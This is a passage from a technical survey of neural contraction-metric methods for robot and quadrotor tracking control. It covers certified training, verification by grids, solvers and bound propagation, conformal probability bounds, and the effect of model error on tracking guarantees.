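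C3M describes a quadrotor's attitude by three angles, which break down at certain orientations. Lo, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods*, use the full rotation matrix instead and restrict the metric to the nine directions in which the drone's state can change. They trained for a small tube on 131,072 samples, and also found that training converges less easily without the auxiliary terms. Training reached α = 1.268. In a simulated spiral flight with disturbances of size up to 1, the output error stayed below 1.268, while a C3M-style controller and a conventional geometric one both exceeded that value.

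Even so, their inequality cannot hold over the full circle of headings they sampled. Suppose the reference is a hovering drone and the real drone hovers at the same place, turned by 180°. Their measure of rotation error is zero at exactly 180°, so the controller applies u\* and the real drone stays at rest. The two states never get closer, so the inequality must fail somewhere on the shortest path between them (our own deduction). The bound of 1.268 is therefore credible only for moderate heading errors.

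The largest advance concerns the loss itself. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, replace the average over samples with a computed bound on the worst violation in a whole region, so that zero loss is a proof for that region. Training took 644 seconds for a quadrotor with ten states. Their controller is also simpler than C3M's. A single network π gives

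u = u\* + π(x) − π(x\*)

which equals u\* when x = x\* and takes two evaluations per control step. In return, the metric has to satisfy the full version of C2. The certificate also leaves two problems that Harapanahalli and colleagues defer to future work, as it enforces no input limits and does not prove that trajectories stay in the region. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and came back.

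### What a low loss leaves open

For C3M and the other methods that train on samples, even zero loss shows only that the penalty was zero at the points and directions tested. Those points are sparse. Each quadrotor sample contains 21 numbers (nine states, nine reference states and three reference controls), so a grid of 130,000 samples would have fewer than two values per variable.

Testing the trained networks on new samples can still miss a wide region where the inequality fails. If the inequality holds at 130,000 new random points, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.0023% of the sampled volume. But in 21 dimensions, a box with that volume can span 60% of the range of every variable (our own arithmetic).

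Uniform sampling also puts few points where the robot will operate. If x and x\* are drawn independently, as Sun and colleagues describe, only about one triple in 400,000 for the wheeled robot has all four state variables within 0.1 of the reference. A training set of 130,000 would probably contain none (our arithmetic). Drawing x\* first and then adding a random error of realistic size would concentrate the samples near the reference, where the robot will operate.

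Sun and colleagues observed that all their simulated trajectories converged even when the inequality did not hold everywhere, so a violation at some states does not mean that the controller fails. With such violations, however, the exponential bound is no longer guaranteed for other runs, because its proof requires the inequality to hold at every point on the path between the robot and its reference. *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* states a stability theorem for controllers trained with C3M's loss. But the theorem assumes that the trained controller stays within a known distance of one that satisfies the inequality everywhere, and a low average loss does not establish that distance.

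## Verifying the trained metric and controller over a whole region

Proving that a trained metric and controller satisfy the contraction inequality throughout a region requires a calculation that covers every state in it, including those between the samples. An engineer can bound how fast the inequality changes between grid points, give it to a logic solver, or compute its range over a whole box of states. All three methods assume the model is exact. The size of robot they can handle depends on the number of variables in the inequality, which can be far larger than the number of states. C3M's controller takes in the reference as well as the state, so its inequality must hold for every combination of x, x\* and u\*. C3M's quadrotor example has 21 such variables, so a grid with ten values for each has 10²¹ points.

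### Grids with a Lipschitz constant

Let g be the largest eigenvalue of Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM, and recall that g must not be positive anywhere in the region. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every point of the region is within τ of some grid point, and g is at most −Lτ at every grid point, then g is not positive anywhere in the region.

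Sun and colleagues build L from bounds on the parts of the inequality. For a constant actuation matrix B their formula simplifies to

L = L_Ṁ + 2S_M(L_A + S_B L_K) + 2L_M(λ + S_A + S_B S_K)

where each S bounds the norm of the matrix in its subscript and each L is that matrix's Lipschitz constant. The formula adds up worst cases that may never occur at the same state, so L usually comes out much too large.

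They applied the method to the wheeled robot, with speeds of 1 to 2 m/s and errors of at most 0.1 in each state variable. The rate was λ = 0.1, compared with 1 in their main experiments on this robot. The formula gave L = 616.8, and they report that the grid check succeeded. But they estimated L_Ṁ from the largest gradient at 10,000 random points. The true maximum may be larger, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

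The grid rule in their paper also needs a correction. It requires neighbouring grid points to be less than τ apart, but in more than four dimensions the centre of a grid cell can still be farther than τ from every grid point. Nine quantities vary in this example (four states, four errors and the reference turning rate), so the centre of a cell is 1.5 times the grid spacing from the nearest grid point. We calculate that if g stays below −1 at the grid points, a correct uniform grid needs about 10²⁷ points, or 5 × 10¹⁸ if the networks do not depend on the robot's position. Sun and colleagues do not report how many points they checked.

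Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, computes every constant rather than estimating it. The program rounds each bound in the unfavourable direction, so a rounding error can cause a rejection but never a false certificate. The systems have fixed dynamics and no controller to train, so the inequality depends only on the state. Even so, a two-state system with a network of six hidden units needed a grid of 64 million points. For polynomial metrics, the typical ratio of slack (the amount by which g stays below zero) to Lipschitz constant was 0.0057. If that ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, the grid would need 2.5 × 10⁵ points for two states, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. We calculate from the same formula that the 21 variables of C3M's quadrotor would need about 10⁶⁷ points.

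### Valid metrics that fail the check

The grid check can reject a metric that satisfies the inequality everywhere, because the slack may be positive but smaller than Lτ. Multiplying M by a constant does not help, because the slack and L scale by the same factor.

Rejections of this kind can also stall training. Preciado used a loop that trains a metric, checks it, adds the points that failed to the training data, and trains again. With a coarse grid of 121 × 121 points, 19 of 20 runs stopped making progress. The loss required less slack than the grid check did, so it had already reached zero and the optimiser had nothing left to reduce. Raising the required slack after each rejection made the metrics steeper and increased L by a factor of up to ten million, and all 20 runs failed.

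With a grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, the loop certified 19 of 20 runs under the rising slack requirement and 20 of 20 under the fixed one, so the grid mattered much more than the training rule. If a metric fails verification, it makes sense to refine the grid or tighten L before retraining.

A constant metric is worth trying first. For the polynomial system in these experiments, Preciado later found that M = diag(12, 1) satisfies the inequality on the whole region. The proof requires checking two small matrices by hand. This metric has κ = 3.5, while the certified bounds on κ for the learned metrics ranged from 5.0 to 9.3.

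### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula. To verify an inequality over a region, an engineer uses the solver to search for a state there that violates it. If the solver finds one, that state can be added to the training data. If it proves that none exists, the inequality holds throughout the region. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), which uses this method for neural Lyapunov functions, treats this second result as equivalent to an analytical proof.

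In *Computation and Formal Verification of Neural Network Contraction Metrics*, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2024) trained neural metrics for systems with fixed dynamics and then verified them with an SMT solver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain why this approach scales badly in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Fitzsimmons and Liu use Sylvester's criterion, which replaces a matrix inequality with conditions on determinants. For n states, the version for matrices that may have zero eigenvalues involves 2ⁿ − 1 determinants, which is 3 for two states and 1,023 for ten. A strict inequality needs only n determinants, but for ten states the largest expands into 3.6 million products (our own arithmetic), and each factor can contain the output of a neural network.

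Sun and colleagues report that SMT solvers could not handle C3M's networks, which have 128 hidden units each. For now, SMT solving suits small networks and systems with few states.

### Bounding the inequality over a box of states

Bound propagation computes a guaranteed range for a quantity over a whole box of states. For example, if a network unit computes tanh(2x1 − x2), with x1 between 0 and 0.1 and x2 between 0 and 0.2, then the input to tanh is between −0.2 and 0.2. The slope of tanh there is between 0.961 and 1, so the unit's derivative with respect to x1 is between 1.92 and 2 everywhere in the box (our own arithmetic). Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives ranges for the controller, the metric and their derivatives, and from these a range for each entry of the contraction matrix.

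The remaining step is to show that no matrix within those ranges has a positive eigenvalue. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) does this by checking a single matrix. Each diagonal entry is the upper limit of its range, and every other entry is the largest absolute value in its range. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the inequality holds throughout the box. If it does have one, splitting the box tightens the ranges.

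Davydov also uses the test in training. The loss adds up the positive eigenvalues over all boxes, so a loss of zero certifies the whole region. For an inverted pendulum, training began on a tiny region around the upright position, initially split into 256 boxes, and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. After 20,000 passes, the certificate covered angles up to 160° from upright and angular speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

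The pendulum's controller network limits the control torque to four times the largest torque that gravity can exert, and because this limit is part of the network, the certificate accounts for saturation. Davydov sets λ to zero in the derivation for simplicity, so the test shows only that distances under the metric do not grow. A designer who needs a convergence rate must put the term 2λM back.

The single-matrix test also discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries, which can make it far too conservative when there are many states. For example, the ten-by-ten matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but the test changes its off-diagonal entries to +1, and the resulting matrix has an eigenvalue of 8.

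Preciado combines bounds over boxes with a program that keeps splitting any box where the result is inconclusive. For three metrics on the two-state polynomial system, this took 47 to 121 boxes and at most 0.12 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for the grid check. On a three-state system, certified runs typically took about 10,000 boxes, and 9 of 20 runs were still inconclusive at the limit of 12,000. On a model of two connected power generators, no metric passed on the middle-sized region with a limit of 8,191 boxes. Two of them passed with eight times as many boxes and no further training, so running out of boxes is not evidence that a metric is wrong.

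### The ten-state quadrotor

Harapanahalli and colleagues certified a controller and metric for a quadrotor with ten states, the largest system among these verification results. Their main improvement reduces the error that bound propagation introduces when a variable appears more than once, as happens often in the contraction matrix. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated.

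They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + m_low I, where a network outputs the upper triangular matrix Θ(x). Let J be the Jacobian of the closed loop with u = π(x), where π is the trained policy network. They then bound the matrix

G = m_low(J + λI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + λI))

which need not be symmetric. Adding G to its transpose gives exactly Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM, so bounding G is enough to prove the original inequality. G is easier to bound because it combines Θ̇ with ΘJ before multiplying by Θᵀ.

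Their scalar example shows the benefit. Suppose Θ is between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.5 and m_low = 0. Interval arithmetic puts the usual expression between −5.75 and 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction because the upper limit is positive. Interval arithmetic on 2G, which equals the usual expression, gives −5 to 0 and proves contraction. By our own calculation, the second range is also exact in this case.

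The quadrotor verification uses linear bound propagation, which bounds each quantity by linear functions of the state instead of constants and so keeps some of the relation between variables. The result is still a range for each of the 100 entries of G. Checking every combination of upper and lower limits would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, more than 10³⁰.

A theorem by Rohn reduces the number of matrices to 2ⁿ. Let G_c contain the midpoints of the ranges and G_r their half-widths. For any vector v, the largest value of vᵀGv over the ranges is vᵀG_c v + |v|ᵀG_r|v|, where |v| has the absolute values of v as its entries. This depends on the choice of limits only through the signs of v, so it is enough to check

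G_c + diag(s) G_r diag(s), for every vector s with entries +1 or −1

With ten states there are 1,024 such matrices, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Reversing every sign in s gives the same matrix, so only 512 need checking (our own arithmetic). Unlike the single-matrix test, this test adds no conservatism beyond what the ranges already introduced.

The tracking law u = u\* + π(x) − π(x\*) keeps the reference out of this calculation. The terms u\* − π(x\*) do not depend on x, so they only add a time-varying input to the closed loop. Under the full version of condition C2, this input does not affect the contraction inequality. C2 holds by construction because the quadrotor's metric depends only on position and velocity, which the inputs do not drive directly. One check over ten states therefore covers every reference, whereas C3M's inequality must include the reference as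 extra variables.

Training followed the same pattern as Davydov's. Each time the loss reached zero, the region grew by 1% of its final size. Harapanahalli and colleagues split only the ranges of roll and pitch, each into ten parts, which gave 100 boxes. Both networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Training took 644 seconds, including 62 seconds to compile the program, and ran for 10,479 steps on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

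They don't describe any outward rounding like Preciado's, and a loss of exactly zero leaves no margin for rounding errors. Training for a slightly higher rate than the one to be certified would add one.

### Reading the quadrotor certificate

The certified region covers positions within 10 m of the origin and velocities up to 5 m/s on each axis. Thrust can be up to a third above or below the value needed to hover. Roll and pitch are limited to π/8 (22.5°), and yaw to 90° either way. In this region, the metric's eigenvalues are between 1 and 50, and the contraction rate is 0.1 per second.

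These numbers give κ = √50 ≈ 7.1, so the guarantee allows the error to grow to about seven times its initial value. The bound is still 2.6 times the initial error after 10 seconds. It falls below the initial error only after about 19.6 seconds, and below a tenth of it after 43 seconds (our arithmetic). A drone that avoids obstacles has to react much faster than that. The trained metric may have a narrower range of eigenvalues than the limits require, in which case the real κ is smaller.

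The certificate also covers only small starting errors, although the region is large. Under the ball condition for tracking, the starting error can be at most the reference's distance from the region's edge divided by κ. For a drone hovering level at the region's centre, the nearest limit is the tilt of π/8 ≈ 0.39 radians, so the starting error can be at most 0.39/7.1 ≈ 0.056, in units that mix metres, metres per second and radians. A drone that starts 5 cm from its planned position is covered if everything else is exact. If the reference tilts by 0.2 radians (a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s²), the limit drops to 0.027 (our own arithmetic).

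Exact geodesic distances could allow more distant starting positions. In the most favourable case, the metric would weight tilt errors by 50 and position errors by 1. By our calculation, a ball under that metric could include starting positions up to 2.8 m away before it reached the tilt limit. We cannot tell from the published eigenvalue bounds how close the trained metric comes to this case.

Harapanahalli and colleagues started their simulations from random states throughout the region, so most runs began far outside what the simple ball argument covers. All the runs converged. The researchers suggest that overestimates in bound propagation may make the controller more robust than they can certify. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from test runs.

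Because forward invariance is unproven, a planner has to check the ball condition along each new path. Davydov's built-in limit on π's outputs could supply the missing input limits. If each output of π stays between −s and s, the correction π(x) − π(x\*) cannot exceed 2s. By our own arithmetic, setting s to a quarter of an actuator's limit would leave half of that limit for the reference. Adding the built-in limit would require a new training run, and a tight limit might shrink the region.

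### Discrete time and controllers with kinks

Digital controllers update at fixed intervals, so some researchers model the closed loop as a map from one state to the next, x_{k+1} = F(x_k). Li and colleagues verify contraction for such maps. Their condition compares two nearby states x and y directly:

(F(x) − F(y))ᵀM(F(x))(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ r²(x − y)ᵀM(x)(x − y)

Here r is a number below 1. If the condition holds for every pair of states closer than some fixed threshold, and the set is forward invariant, distances shrink at every step by a factor only slightly weaker than r. The condition uses no derivatives of the closed loop, so it also applies to ReLU controllers, which are not differentiable everywhere. Because it compares two numbers instead of matrices, a standard neural network verifier can check it. The verification uses α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with repeated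 splitting of the region.

They first verify a Lyapunov function to obtain a forward-invariant set, which the quadrotor certificate lacks. The table shows how much of that set they then certified as contracting, with a trained metric and with a constant one. All four systems have two states and a time step of 0.05.

| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Time to verify neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
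| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The comparison favours the neural metrics because the constant ones came from quadratic Lyapunov functions rather than from a search for the best constant metric. The pendulum result is more important because Li and colleagues certified a network controller that other researchers had already trained for stability, without changing it.

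The pendulum took hours even though it has only two states, while training and certifying the quadrotor took less than 11 minutes. One likely reason is that Harapanahalli and colleagues trained their networks to have tight bounds, whereas Li and colleagues trained the metric on violations found by a fast search and ran the verifier only at the end. The discrete condition also doubles the number of variables, because it involves both a state and a displacement.

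The discrete certificates cover convergence to one resting state, but not tracking. They also apply to a simplified model that holds the rate of change constant during each step. A small improvement per step can still be useful, since a factor of 0.99 every 0.05 seconds corresponds to a rate of 0.2 per second (our arithmetic).

### A probability bound from test runs

Sun and colleagues offer a second kind of guarantee that does not require the contraction inequality to hold everywhere. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a bound on the next one. An engineer simulates random test cases, each with a starting state, a reference starting state and a reference control, and gives each a score, such as the area under the tracking error curve. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all the scores.

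With 100 test runs, the next score exceeds the 96th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. The method needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound at this 5% level (our own arithmetic). The paper misprints the probability of exceeding the 95% quantile as at most 95%, when it should be at most 5%.

The number of runs does not depend on the number of states, and the method works for any controller, even one without a metric. Sun and colleagues used it to score every method they compared. The method's estimates are also much less conservative than a proof's bounds. The curve fitted to C3M's quadrotor errors has a rate of 1.08 and an overshoot of 3.6, while the certificate of Harapanahalli and colleagues for a similar quadrotor model gives a rate of 0.1 and an overshoot of 7.1. The controllers differ, so only part of this gap comes from the conservative bounds in the proof.

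The guarantee applies to a random future run, not to every state. Up to 5% of runs may exceed the bound by any amount, and they may all start in the same corner of the region. The bound also depends on how the engineer draws the test cases. Sun and colleagues built their reference controls from random sums of sine waves. A planner that steers around a pedestrian produces sharper and less varied manoeuvres, and the 5% figure applies to them only if the engineer tests on paths from that planner.

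However, the engineer can collect the runs on the physical robot, and the scores then include the effect of any model error present during the tests. None of the proofs above accounts for this error.

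## Calculating what model error does to the guarantee

Sharma and colleagues observe that methods for training certificates usually assume precise knowledge of the dynamics. The real robot obeys

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + d(x, u, t)

where d is the model error. The controller still computes u from f and B, and the planner still uses them to build its references. How much of the guarantee remains depends on the size of d, but also on how fast d changes from state to state and on whether the inputs can push against it.

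### A bounded error leaves a tube

Suppose |d| never exceeds a constant ε. Let R be the geodesic distance between the reference and the robot, so that E = R². Without model error, the controller ensures dR/dt ≤ −λR. As an earlier section showed, the rate of change of E depends only on what happens at the two ends of the geodesic, and the error changes only the velocity at the robot's end. It adds the term γ′(1)ᵀM(x)d to ½ dE/dt. A geodesic has constant speed, so γ′(1) has length R under the metric, and the added term is at most R√(dᵀMd). Since ½ dE/dt = R dR/dt, dividing by R gives

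dR/dt ≤ −λR + √(dᵀMd) ≤ −λR + √m_high ε

Solving this inequality and converting to ordinary distance gives the tracking tube:

|x − x\*| ≤ κ exp(−λt) |x(0) − x\*(0)| + (κε/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

The effect of the starting error fades, leaving an error of at most κε/λ. Sun et al. and Tsukamoto et al. prove the same bound for external disturbances such as wind. The derivation uses only the distance to the reference, so it also covers geodesic controllers that do not make the closed loop contract in every direction.

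Sun and colleagues trained their drone controllers with λ = 0.5. If the metric reaches κ = 10, the maximum their training limits allow, the tube has radius 20ε. The quadrotor certificate described in the previous section has κ = 7.1 and λ = 0.1, so its tube has radius 71ε. A drone hovering at the centre of the certified region is 0.39 radians from the tilt limit, so the tube fits only if ε is below 0.0055. We calculate that, for a one-kilogram drone, an unmodelled force equal to the weight of about half a gram reaches that value.

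These factors are large, but a bound that does not use contraction is far worse. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the standard bound of this kind, which grows exponentially with time. If the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of 1 per second, this bound allows an error of about 22,000ε after 10 seconds (our arithmetic).

The ratio κ/λ also determines which metric to prefer when model error is the main concern. In the linear example dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2, dx2/dt = −x2, the metric diag(1, k²) gave λ = 1 − 2/k and κ = k. The tube factor κ/λ is therefore k²/(k − 2), which is 9 for k = 3, falls to its minimum of 8 at k = 4, and rises to 18.3 for k = 16. A constant error in the worst direction produces a lasting tracking error of 4.24ε, so the best of these bounds, 8ε, is less than twice an error that can occur (our own arithmetic).

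Knowing the direction of the error makes the tube smaller, because √(dᵀMd) can replace √m_high ε. With k = 4, the tube is 2ε if the error affects only dx1/dt and 8ε if it affects only dx2/dt (our arithmetic). The robust metric of Sharma and colleagues includes this information in a matrix B_w(x), which specifies the directions in which a disturbance can act.

The calculation is partly circular because the bound ε must hold wherever the robot may go, including the whole tube, and the tube's size depends on ε. An engineer can resolve this by fixing a region, bounding the error over it, and then checking that the resulting tube stays inside. If the tube extends outside the region, the calculation does not establish the guarantee, because the error has not been bounded there.

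### An error that grows with distance and feedback

A learned model is usually most accurate near its training data, so a single ε for the whole state space may be enormous. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, use a bound that varies from place to place. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the error over state-control pairs. If the error at a training point (x_i, u_i) has size e_i, then

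|d(x, u)| ≤ e_i + L |(x, u) − (x_i, u_i)|

The next section describes how to estimate L. The distance from the robot to the data is at most the distance from the reference to the data plus the distance from the robot to the reference. Let ε0 be the error bound on the reference itself, using whichever training point gives the smallest value. Suppose also that the feedback satisfies |u − u\*| ≤ δu |x − x\*|. Then

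|d| ≤ ε0 + L(1 + δu) |x − x\*|

The ordinary distance |x − x\*| is at most R/√m_low. Substituting this into the inequality for R gives

dR/dt ≤ −(λ − κL(1 + δu))R + √m_high ε0

The error now works against the contraction. A large tracking error takes the robot to states and inputs where the model is worse, which in turn increases the tracking error. The effective rate is λ − κL(1 + δu), and if it is positive, the lasting tube is

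κε0 / (λ − κL(1 + δu))

With κ = 10 and λ = 0.5, L(1 + δu) must stay below 0.05 for this argument to give a finite tube for all time. The table shows how the bound, which we calculated ourselves, worsens for a robot that starts exactly on its reference.

| L(1 + δu) | Effective rate | Bound after 5 s | Lasting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 18ε0 | 20ε0 |
| 0.025 | 0.25 | 29ε0 | 40ε0 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 39ε0 | 100ε0 |
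| 0.05 | 0 | 50ε0 | none |
| 0.06 | −0.1 | 65ε0 | none |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 224ε0 | none |

A short manoeuvre still has a usable bound when the effective rate is negative, if ε0 is small enough. Because ε0 also varies along the path, a planner can integrate the inequality for each candidate path and prefer those close to the data. Chou and colleagues' planner does this.

The factor δu accounts for aggressive feedback, since a large correction can take the input far from the inputs in the training data. Chou and colleagues' formula for δu divides by a measure of how strongly the inputs act, so weak actuators make δu large. Their sum 1 + δu is slightly larger than necessary. It can be replaced by √(1 + δu²), because the combined length of the state and input deviations is at most √(1 + δu²) times the tracking error (our own derivation). For δu = 1, this lowers the factor from 2 to 1.41.

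A hard limit on the feedback can help more. Chou and colleagues use a learned controller with a tanh that keeps the correction within a trained limit ū. The error bound is then ε0 + Lū + L|x − x\*|, and the condition becomes λ > κL. By our arithmetic, with L = 0.02 and the same κ and λ, the tube is 33ε0 + 0.67 if the correction cannot exceed 1, which is large but finite. Without this limit, δu = 4 makes L(1 + δu) equal to 0.1, and there is no lasting tube.

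Violating the condition does not show that the robot will go unstable. In the earlier linear example dx1/dt = x1 + x2, dx2/dt = u, the controller u = −8x1 − 4x2 has λ = 0.5 and κ = 5.8. If the motor delivers less than the commanded input, the guarantee covers a shortfall of only about 1%, yet the closed loop returns to the origin as long as the motor delivers more than 25% of the command. The condition is much less conservative for some other errors. For dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2, dx2/dt = −x2 with k = 4, the guarantee holds for L up to 0.125, and adding 0.25x1 to dx2/dt is enough to stop the system from converging (our own arithmetic). The condition has to cover the worst error with a given L, and for that error it is within a factor of two of the actual limit in this example.

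### A small error with a large derivative

A tube limits how far the robot is from its reference. It does not imply that two trajectories of the real robot approach each other. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −0.5x, and the true system is

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The error never exceeds 0.01 and κ = 1, so the tube around the reference x\* = 0 has radius 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. But the derivative of the error at x = 0 is 1, so a small gap between two trajectories there grows at rate 0.5 instead of shrinking at rate 0.5 as it does in the model. The true system has an unstable equilibrium at 0 and stable ones at about ±0.019. Two robots that start a millionth of a unit apart, on either side of 0, end up about 0.038 apart (our own arithmetic).

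Both trajectories stay inside the tube, so the tube bound holds even though incremental stability fails. Each true trajectory ends up within κε/λ of the reference, so two of them end up within 2κε/λ of each other. Here that bound is 0.04, slightly more than the actual distance of 0.038.

The derivative of the error makes the difference. If the error were 0.01 sin(10x), the bound on its size and the tube would be the same, but its derivative would never exceed 0.1. All trajectories would then converge to each other at a rate of at least 0.4. More generally, putting the true dynamics into the contraction inequality adds the terms

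∂_d M + DᵀM + MD

where D is the derivative of d along the closed loop, including its dependence on x through u. For a constant metric, the first term is zero and the contraction rate falls by at most κ|D|. If M varies with the state, ∂_d M appears because the real robot moves through the metric in a slightly different direction from the model. If M changes by at most G per unit of distance, this costs up to εG/(2m_low) more (our own derivation).

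Testing a learned model on new measurements of dx/dt checks only the size of d, so it can justify a tube but does not show that the real closed loop contracts. Accordingly, Tsukamoto and colleagues' theorem for learned models bounds the distance between a trajectory of the model and one of the true system, assuming that the model contracts and its error is at most ε. It gives no rate at which two trajectories of the true system converge.

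The tube is enough for avoiding obstacles, but contraction of the real system matters for repeatability. If the true system is dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.01, every run converges to 0.02, and an engineer can measure this offset and subtract it. With the sine error, the sign of the offset depends on where the run started, so no fixed correction removes it.

### An error that no input can remove

The errors above leave the robot near its target or at least leave open the possibility of a better controller. An error in a direction that the input cannot control can make the task itself impossible. The two-state example from the section on computing the control was

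dx1/dt = −x1 − x1³ + x2², dx2/dt = u

With W = I, it satisfies the CCM conditions for every λ below 1. Now suppose the true coefficient of x1 is +0.2 instead of −1:

dx1/dt = 0.2x1 − x1³ + x2²

The origin with u = 0 is still a valid reference. But when x1 is between 0 and √0.2 ≈ 0.447, the first two terms sum to a positive number and x2² is never negative, so x1 increases until it reaches at least 0.447, whatever the input. If x1 starts out positive, no controller can bring the state back to 0 (our derivation).

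The true system violates the CCM condition of Manchester and Slotine. At the origin, a small gap in x1 between trajectories grows at rate 0.2 and the input has no first-order effect on it, so no metric can satisfy the condition. The certificate was correct for the model, but it relied on natural damping that the robot does not have.

Data from near the target might not reveal the problem, because the model error in the first equation, d = 1.2x1, is only 0.012 at x1 = 0.01 and could be indistinguishable from sensor noise. An engineer who completes the tube calculation does get a warning. On the region where |x1| ≤ a, the error bound is 1.2a. Because λ is below 1, the tube's radius is more than 1.2a, so the tube does not fit inside the region for any a. The Lipschitz condition also fails, since L is at least 1.2 (our arithmetic).

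### Matched and unmatched error

An error of the same size in the second equation would be much easier to handle. If the true equation is dx2/dt = u + 1.2x2, the controller can subtract 1.2x2 from its input and recover the model exactly. Control engineers call an error matched if it has the form d = B(x)φ(x), and so acts like an unknown addition to the input. An unmatched error has a component that no input can cancel directly. For the wheeled robot, a steering motor that turns too slowly causes a matched error, whereas tyre slip affects the position equations and is unmatched.

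Lopez and Slotine prove that if a metric satisfies C1 and C2 for the model, it also satisfies them for a true system with a matched error. Adding Bφ to the drift introduces two groups of terms into C1. The terms that contain the derivative of φ have B as a factor, so they vanish in the directions where C1 must hold, which are those with ηᵀB = 0. The remaining terms cancel because of C2. An engineer can therefore keep the metric without knowing φ.

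The old controller may still fail. For the target at the origin, its control law was u = −x2 − ⅔x2³. With the extra 1.2x2 term, the second equation becomes dx2/dt = 0.2x2 − ⅔x2³, and x2 settles at ±0.55 instead of 0. Raising the multiplier ρ by 2.4 adds −1.2x2 to the control and restores convergence with the same metric and rate (our calculation).

Higher gain can also shrink the effect of a matched error that nobody has identified. Lopez and Slotine write the error as known functions of the state multiplied by unknown constants that lie in known ranges. They add a feedback term with an adjustable gain g. For a system with one input, the squared geodesic distance then satisfies

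dE/dt ≤ −2λE + |Δθ|²/(2g)

where Δθ lists the widths of the ranges. The lasting error is proportional to 1/√g, so quadrupling the gain halves it. Motor limits put a ceiling on g, and so does the factor δu if the model error grows with the input.

Unmatched errors also affect the reference. With a matched error, the robot can still follow the planned path x\*(t) by using u\* − φ(x\*) instead of u\*. With an unmatched error, the path may be impossible to follow. In our own example, the model is dx1/dt = x1 + x2, dx2/dt = u, and its state can rest at (1, −1). If the true first equation is dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + 0.1, the state can rest at (1, −1.1) or (0.9, −1), but not at (1, −1), so no tracking controller can remove the lasting error from a plan to rest there. For unmatched errors, *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) therefore recomputes the reference whenever the estimate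 of the unknown parameters changes.

The metric may also have to change. For the same linear model, the metric M = (5, 2; 2, 1) worked because gaps along (1, −2) shrink at rate 1. If the true equation is dx1/dt = 1.5x1 + x2, they shrink at rate 0.5, and if the coefficient of x1 is 2, they do not shrink at all. The robot is still controllable when the coefficient is 2, and M = (10, 3; 3, 1) restores the rate of 1, but κ rises from 5.8 to 10.9 (our arithmetic). *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* handles this by requiring a valid metric for every possible value of the parameters.

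This linear example belongs to an intermediate class that Lopez and Slotine call extended matched. The input acts on x1 only indirectly, by driving x2. They mention electric motors and other systems with actuator dynamics as practical cases. Their method requires this indirect effect, which disappears at x2 = 0 in the two-state example because the input affects x1 only through x2². The method therefore cannot handle the loss of damping there.

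Switching metrics while the robot moves causes another problem. If M depends on a parameter estimate, updating the estimate changes the measured distance even when the robot stands still, and Lopez and Slotine note that the input cannot always cancel this change. *Adaptive Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (Gessow and Lopez, 2023) gives a condition on the metric that keeps the tracking error bounded during such updates.

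### A wrong actuation matrix

An error in B affects the certificate in more ways than an error in f, because B determines the directions in which the designer checks the CCM conditions. In the linear example, B = (0, 1) and the annihilator is η = (1, 0). If the true matrix is (β, 1), the input also pushes x1 and the annihilator is (1, −β), so the designer has checked the inequality in the wrong direction. For λ = 0.5, the metric M = (5, 2; 2, 1) remains valid only for β between −0.29 and 0.69. The metric fails at every positive rate when β is below −0.33. The controller u = −8x1 − 4x2 no longer stabilizes the system when β is below −0.375 (our calculation).

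The Killing condition C2, which keeps the input out of the contraction inequality, can also fail. Manchester and Chaffey (2017), in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*, define for each column b of B the matrix

H = ∂_b M + (∂b/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂b/∂x)

Then δxᵀHδx is the amount by which one unit of input changes the growth rate of δxᵀMδx. C2 sets H to zero. If the true b differs from the model's, H is generally not zero, and its effect grows with the size of the input. In the two-state example, suppose the true b is (−0.1x1, 1) instead of (0, 1). The two are identical at x1 = 0, but a gap in x1 now changes at the rate −1 − 0.1u. Designing for faster convergence on the model then makes the real system worse. An input of −28.5, the first control in the earlier table for λ = 0.9, makes the gap grow at rate 1.85, and no feedback correction can stop it at that moment. An input of −6.3, the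 value for λ = 0.5, leaves the gap shrinking at rate 0.37 (our own arithmetic).

Chou and colleagues can build C2 into a learned model by restricting B to a block of zeros above a trained block, as in the kernel method. If the real inputs also directly affect the states in the zero block, that effect becomes part of d, and the engineer has to include it in L.

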